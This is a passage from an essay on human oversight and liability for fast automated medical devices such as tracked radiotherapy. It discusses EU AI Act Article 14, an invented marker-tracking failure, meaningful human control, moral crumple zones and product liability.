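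This narrows the category less for medical devices than it might seem to, because a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the manufacturer calls its purpose. For example, software that predicts where a tumour will be qualifies even if the manufacturer markets it as a way to make treatment more efficient, because a wrong prediction could send the beam into healthy tissue. Software that predicts when the next patient will be ready probably doesn't qualify.

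### Will medical devices stay under the Act?

The AI Act still applies fully to medical devices, but the EU may take them out of its main rules by moving them from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. AI in products under Section A must meet the high-risk requirements directly. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under Section B, and these do not include Article 14, which requires human oversight.

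The conflicting accounts come mostly from two attempts to move medical devices to Section B. Medical Device Network reported that the European Parliament voted for the move in March 2026, while negotiating the AI amendments. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted the AI Act and device law to apply in parallel, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. In June, Parliament replaced its March amendments with the text agreed with the Council (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The final regulation moved only machinery to Section B.

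The other attempt, still under way, is the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (December 2025), which would change device law and move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's list. High-risk requirements would then apply to these devices only if the Commission adopted a further act applying them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. For machinery, by contrast, the EU required the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the sector's own law.

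Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported on 25 November 2026 that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies. The change will not become law until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

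Hogan Lovells argues that the proposal is not deregulation. Device law would still require evidence of safety and, for riskier devices, an independent assessment. But unless the Commission adopted a further act, manufacturers would have no direct duty under Article 14 to enable oversight. TÜV-Verband warns that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements would leave safety gaps. Its members earn money from testing, so they have a financial interest in keeping the checks, but the concern is fair for a device whose dangerous errors a user cannot see.

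### The UK's National Commission

Britain is still deciding what its rules should be. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published recommendations for a future framework in September 2026, in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. The Commission's chairs write that patients, carers and the public consistently stressed the importance of human oversight and wanted accountability to stay clear as the technology spreads.

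The chairs describe the public's challenge as finding a way for AI and people each to do what they are good at. For a tracking beam, that would mean letting the machine follow each breath while people choose the patient, set the limits and deal with a pause. The principle is sensible, but it doesn't settle the difficult cases. Many devices, for instance, need someone both to recognise that a patient is in distress, which people do well, and to watch a screen for an hour in case something goes wrong, which they do poorly.

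The recommendations cover regulation throughout a product's life, not just approval before sale, as well as the responsibilities of the wider health system. This suits fast devices because many of their errors are found only when someone reviews the records. Manufacturers will not have to follow the recommendations unless the government or the regulator turns them into rules.

### Testing the user or enabling oversight

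The American and European approaches would produce different evidence about the same device. Suppose a neural network follows a marker in the prostate and occasionally locks on to the wrong object. For Article 14, the manufacturer might show that the screen displays the marker, that the training explains this error and that the radiographer can stop the beam. Under the FDA's approach to closed-loop devices, the manufacturer would introduce the error during simulated treatments and count how many radiographers stopped the beam in time.

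The test is more informative because the device can fail it. If only four of 15 radiographers notice the wrong marker before the prostate leaves the margin, the device needs a clearer display or an automatic check, however good the manual is. A device with this problem could still meet a general duty to enable oversight, since each item on the list would be in place.

Article 14 goes further in other ways. It will be binding, it covers normal operation as well as takeovers, and it is paired with a duty on hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A manufacturer that tests its device with alert volunteers would not find out that a hospital had given one radiographer three screens to watch.

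The two approaches are compatible. The technical standards that will explain how to comply with the AI Act are late, and they could still define effective oversight by its results. For each hazard assigned to a person, a standard could require the manufacturer to state the time until harm and test whether typical users respond within it. Every user would fail this test for a FLASH beam, so the manufacturer would instead have to prove that the automatic shutdown works, as accelerator manufacturers already do for their dose monitors.

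## Who is responsible when the person in charge could not have intervened?

Most of the responsibility should fall on people who could have prevented the harm earlier, when they designed the device, tested it, bought it or reviewed its records. The operator should answer only for what they could have noticed and changed. Operators are sometimes blamed for more than that, partly because they are the easiest people to find after an accident.

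### An invented case

Suppose a woman is having tracked radiotherapy for a lung tumour, in four eight-minute sessions of 12 Gy each. Doctors have placed a gold marker beside the tumour, and the machine locates it on x-ray images ten times a second. A surgical clip from an earlier operation lies 12 mm away. When she takes a deep breath, the software mistakes the clip for the marker, and the beam follows the clip. Two seconds later the software finds the marker again and the beam returns to the tumour.

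The radiographer sees the box on the screen jump, but the matching score stays good, and the lapse ends before they can work out what the jump means. At a steady dose rate, one lapse puts about 0.05 Gy in the wrong place, which is too little to injure the patient. But this happens 40 times in every session, so the misplaced dose adds up to 2 Gy per session and 8 Gy over the course of treatment. Months later the patient has a damaged oesophagus, and the hospital finds the lapses in the machine's log.

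| | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographer | The box sometimes jumped | Reported the jumps after the first session |
| Oncologist | The patient had a clip near the marker | Asked whether it mattered, or used a plan without tracking |
| Physicist | How the software behaves with a clip in view | Tested this beforehand, and read the log after the first session |
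| Hospital | Nobody routinely read the logs | Given someone the time to read them |
| Manufacturer | Two other hospitals had reported the same mistake | Warned its customers and changed the software |

A simple change to the software would have caught each lapse almost at once by pausing the machine whenever the marker seemed to move faster than 50 mm per second. A jump of 12 mm between images a tenth of a second apart is a speed of 120 mm per second, whereas a lung tumour that moves 20 mm with each breath reaches about 16 mm per second. Reading the log after the first session would have prevented up to 6 of the 8 Gy, and neither measure would have required anyone to act during a lapse.

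### Control without a hand on the switch

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that it still has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases a philosophical account on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper allows that process to include machines and derives two conditions for meaningful human control.

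The first condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. They call this "tracking", which is different from tracking a tumour. A system that gives the right answer today may still fail the condition, because it must also respond correctly if the facts change. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well at first but mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf. The invented radiotherapy machine has the same weakness. It follows a small bright piece of metal, which is nearly always beside the tumour. When the software picks the wrong piece, the machine no longer acts on the reasons for the treatment, which are to hit the tumour and spare the oesophagus.

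The second condition, "tracing", is that someone can trace the system's behaviour back to a person with the right understanding. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. For a machine, at least one person involved in its design or use must be able to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

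The same person has to know the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a "responsibility gap" in which programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The invented case has a similar gap. The manufacturer's engineers know about the clips and assume that hospitals check for them. The oncologist accepts responsibility for the treatment but has never heard of the problem.

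Neither condition requires anyone to act within two seconds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can be in control without being close to the action in space or time, though some critics of autonomous weapons insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. The speed rule would help the machine meet the first condition, and so would declining to track patients who have clips near their markers, much as the two philosophers suggest giving driverless cars separate lanes if they cannot safely deal with cyclists. To meet the second condition, the manufacturer could tell hospitals about the clips, and the hospital could make a physicist responsible for checking them.

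They also discuss pilots whose collision-avoidance system takes over in split-second emergencies. A pilot who neglects to check the aircraft beforehand may be responsible for being unable to avoid a collision later. But pilots depend on engineers and inspectors, and designers have a duty to make those checks possible. The physicist also depends on others, and is unlikely to test the software with a clip in view unless someone has said that clips can confuse it.

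The radiographer does not meet the test for meaningful oversight during a two-second lapse, but the treatment as a whole could still be under human control if other people had done their jobs.

The theory is hard to apply as a rule because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave it to the context how reliably a system must respond and whose reasons count when people disagree. A hospital could also claim to meet the second condition by writing a physicist's name on a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not accept this, since they doubt that military commanders can assess an autonomous weapon just because procedures require them to. The hospital would have to make sure that the physicist understands the software and has time to test it.

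### Why operators get the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The crew had about four minutes to recover, but the warnings misled them. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. According to Elish, American news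 reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the sensors, which Airbus had already begun replacing on other aircraft.

She also points out that regulators certifying an autopilot count it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed by that standard. The same could happen with a drug pump. If the pump switches to its fallback mode as designed and the nurse arrives too late, the log will show that the pump worked and the nurse was slow, even if the hospital had given that nurse too many patients.

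Elish's evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, so it does not show how often operators are wrongly blamed. She does not examine legal liability in detail, and she accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accidents. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave patients overdoses that patients and the press blamed on the manufacturer. Months of inquiry had traced the overdoses to the machine before the public heard about them, and the operators could not have known about the fault.

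The radiographer in the invented case might benefit in the same way, because the injury appears slowly and the log shows the cause. But the log also records 160 lapses while a radiographer was watching. Someone who reads it later, already knowing about the clip, could easily think the problem had been obvious.

### Laws that add a person without a workable job

Legislators often respond to worries about automation by requiring a human in the loop. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The mistake is to assume that adding a person combines the strengths of both. Pairing people with machines creates new problems, such as poor handovers and misplaced trust, which need their own rules.

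In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, by relying on that oversight, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm. Green studied government decisions, which an official may have days to consider. The first flaw is easier to demonstrate with a fast medical device, because engineers can measure how long a person takes to react.

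*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which discusses British and European law, classifies how arrangements with a human in the loop fail. It finds that many failures are outside the control of the person in the loop and warns against "scapegoating" that person.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what the person is there to do. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over after a breakdown, explaining decisions, protecting people's dignity and being accountable. A radiographer can take charge when the machine pauses, but cannot correct a two-second mistake about a marker. If their job description says only that they "oversee the tracking", they may become a "liability sponge", Crootof and colleagues' term for someone who is blamed for harm they had no power to prevent.

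American railway rules are one of the better examples of placing duties on the designer, who can do something about them. Designers of automatic train controls must give the operator adequate warning before the operator has to act, and timely information about what the system is doing and why. They must also design for people's limited memory and capacity to process information. These duties are more specific than those in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

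Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public reviews and approves the decision. The evidence requirement would suit hospitals that rely on radiographers to catch wrong markers. Public approval seems better suited to algorithms that decide who receives welfare benefits than to a hospital's choice of accelerator.

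Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch recommend universal standards for the autonomy levels of healthcare robots, to clarify who is responsible. These standards would help distinguish a robot that a surgeon steers from one that acts alone, but they would not settle the invented case.

### Why keep a named person in charge?

Despite these criticisms, hospitals still have reason to name a responsible person, because a machine cannot apologise to the injured woman, explain what happened or lose its licence. Elish accepts this reason for holding people accountable and objects mainly to choosing the wrong people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that, besides making someone answer for an accident, responsibility should give them a reason to prevent another.

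Without a named person, each of the five people and organisations in the table could blame another. The radiographer followed the training, the oncologist relied on the physicist, the physicist relied on the manual, and so on. A named person can also stop the hospital from using the device while everyone else is still arguing about the cause.

American aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over its operation. The case for this rule is that the pilot can refuse to take off. Elish objects that automation has spread control among many people while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

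A hospital could avoid part of this problem by naming someone who controls the earlier decisions, such as the lead physicist for tracking. That person would need the authority to refuse patients, take the machine out of use and demand information from the manufacturer. They would have to account for what went wrong, but would deserve blame only if they had neglected something within their power. Crootof and colleagues similarly accept that a person may legitimately be responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

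### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence claim, a court asks whether someone failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused the injury. The woman would probably lose a claim against the radiographer over any single lapse, because even a very attentive radiographer could not have prevented it. A claim about the later sessions would be stronger if the hospital had trained its staff to report jumping markers. Her best claim may be that nobody read the log, since this allowed the error to continue for three more sessions. Hospitals are commonly liable for their employees' negligence, so the hospital would probably pay even if one person had made the mistake.

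In a product liability claim, an injured person would not need to show that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Hospitals can keep an accelerator for more than ten years, so courts will apply both sets of rules for a long time.

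The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. If the woman presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if she shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These provisions would help her because the manufacturer holds the test results and the earlier reports about clips.

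The manufacturer is no less liable to the woman if a third party, such as the radiographer, also contributed to her injury. It may later try to recover some of the money from the hospital, but she does not have to wait for them to settle that. This is a useful protection against the misplaced blame that Elish describes, but it is weaker for people who oversee their own devices, because a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault. If an insulin pump user slept through an alarm, for example, the manufacturer could argue that the user should have responded, and the court would have to decide whether sleeping through it was a fault.

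The directive also gives people up to 25 years to claim for injuries that are slow to appear, compared with the usual ten. This matters in radiotherapy, where a new cancer may develop many years after treatment.

The manufacturer might point in its defence to a line in the manual telling staff to watch the marker. That should be a weak defence, because courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, and a manufacturer can foresee that a radiographer will not diagnose a two-second jump. No court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

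In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims against the maker of a device approved through the FDA's most demanding process. Implanted defibrillators usually go through that process, but radiotherapy accelerators generally do not. A patient with a badly designed defibrillator may therefore find it easier to sue the doctor who programmed it than the company that designed it.

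### Two disputes over automated cars

The best-known legal tests of these ideas involve cars. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had failed to identify her correctly, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

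Vasquez was in a different position from the radiographer. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and that the car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, which would have given an attentive driver time to brake. They also criticised Uber for failing to guard against drivers becoming complacent. It was reasonable to hold Vasquez partly responsible. But only she faced criminal charges, even though Uber had designed a job that required watching a car drive itself for long periods.

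In August 2025, a Florida jury in a civil case found a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver, who was using Tesla's Autopilot system, had reached for a dropped phone before the car hit Benavides Leon. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The jury held the manufacturer partly responsible even though the driver's mistake was much clearer than anything the radiographer did.
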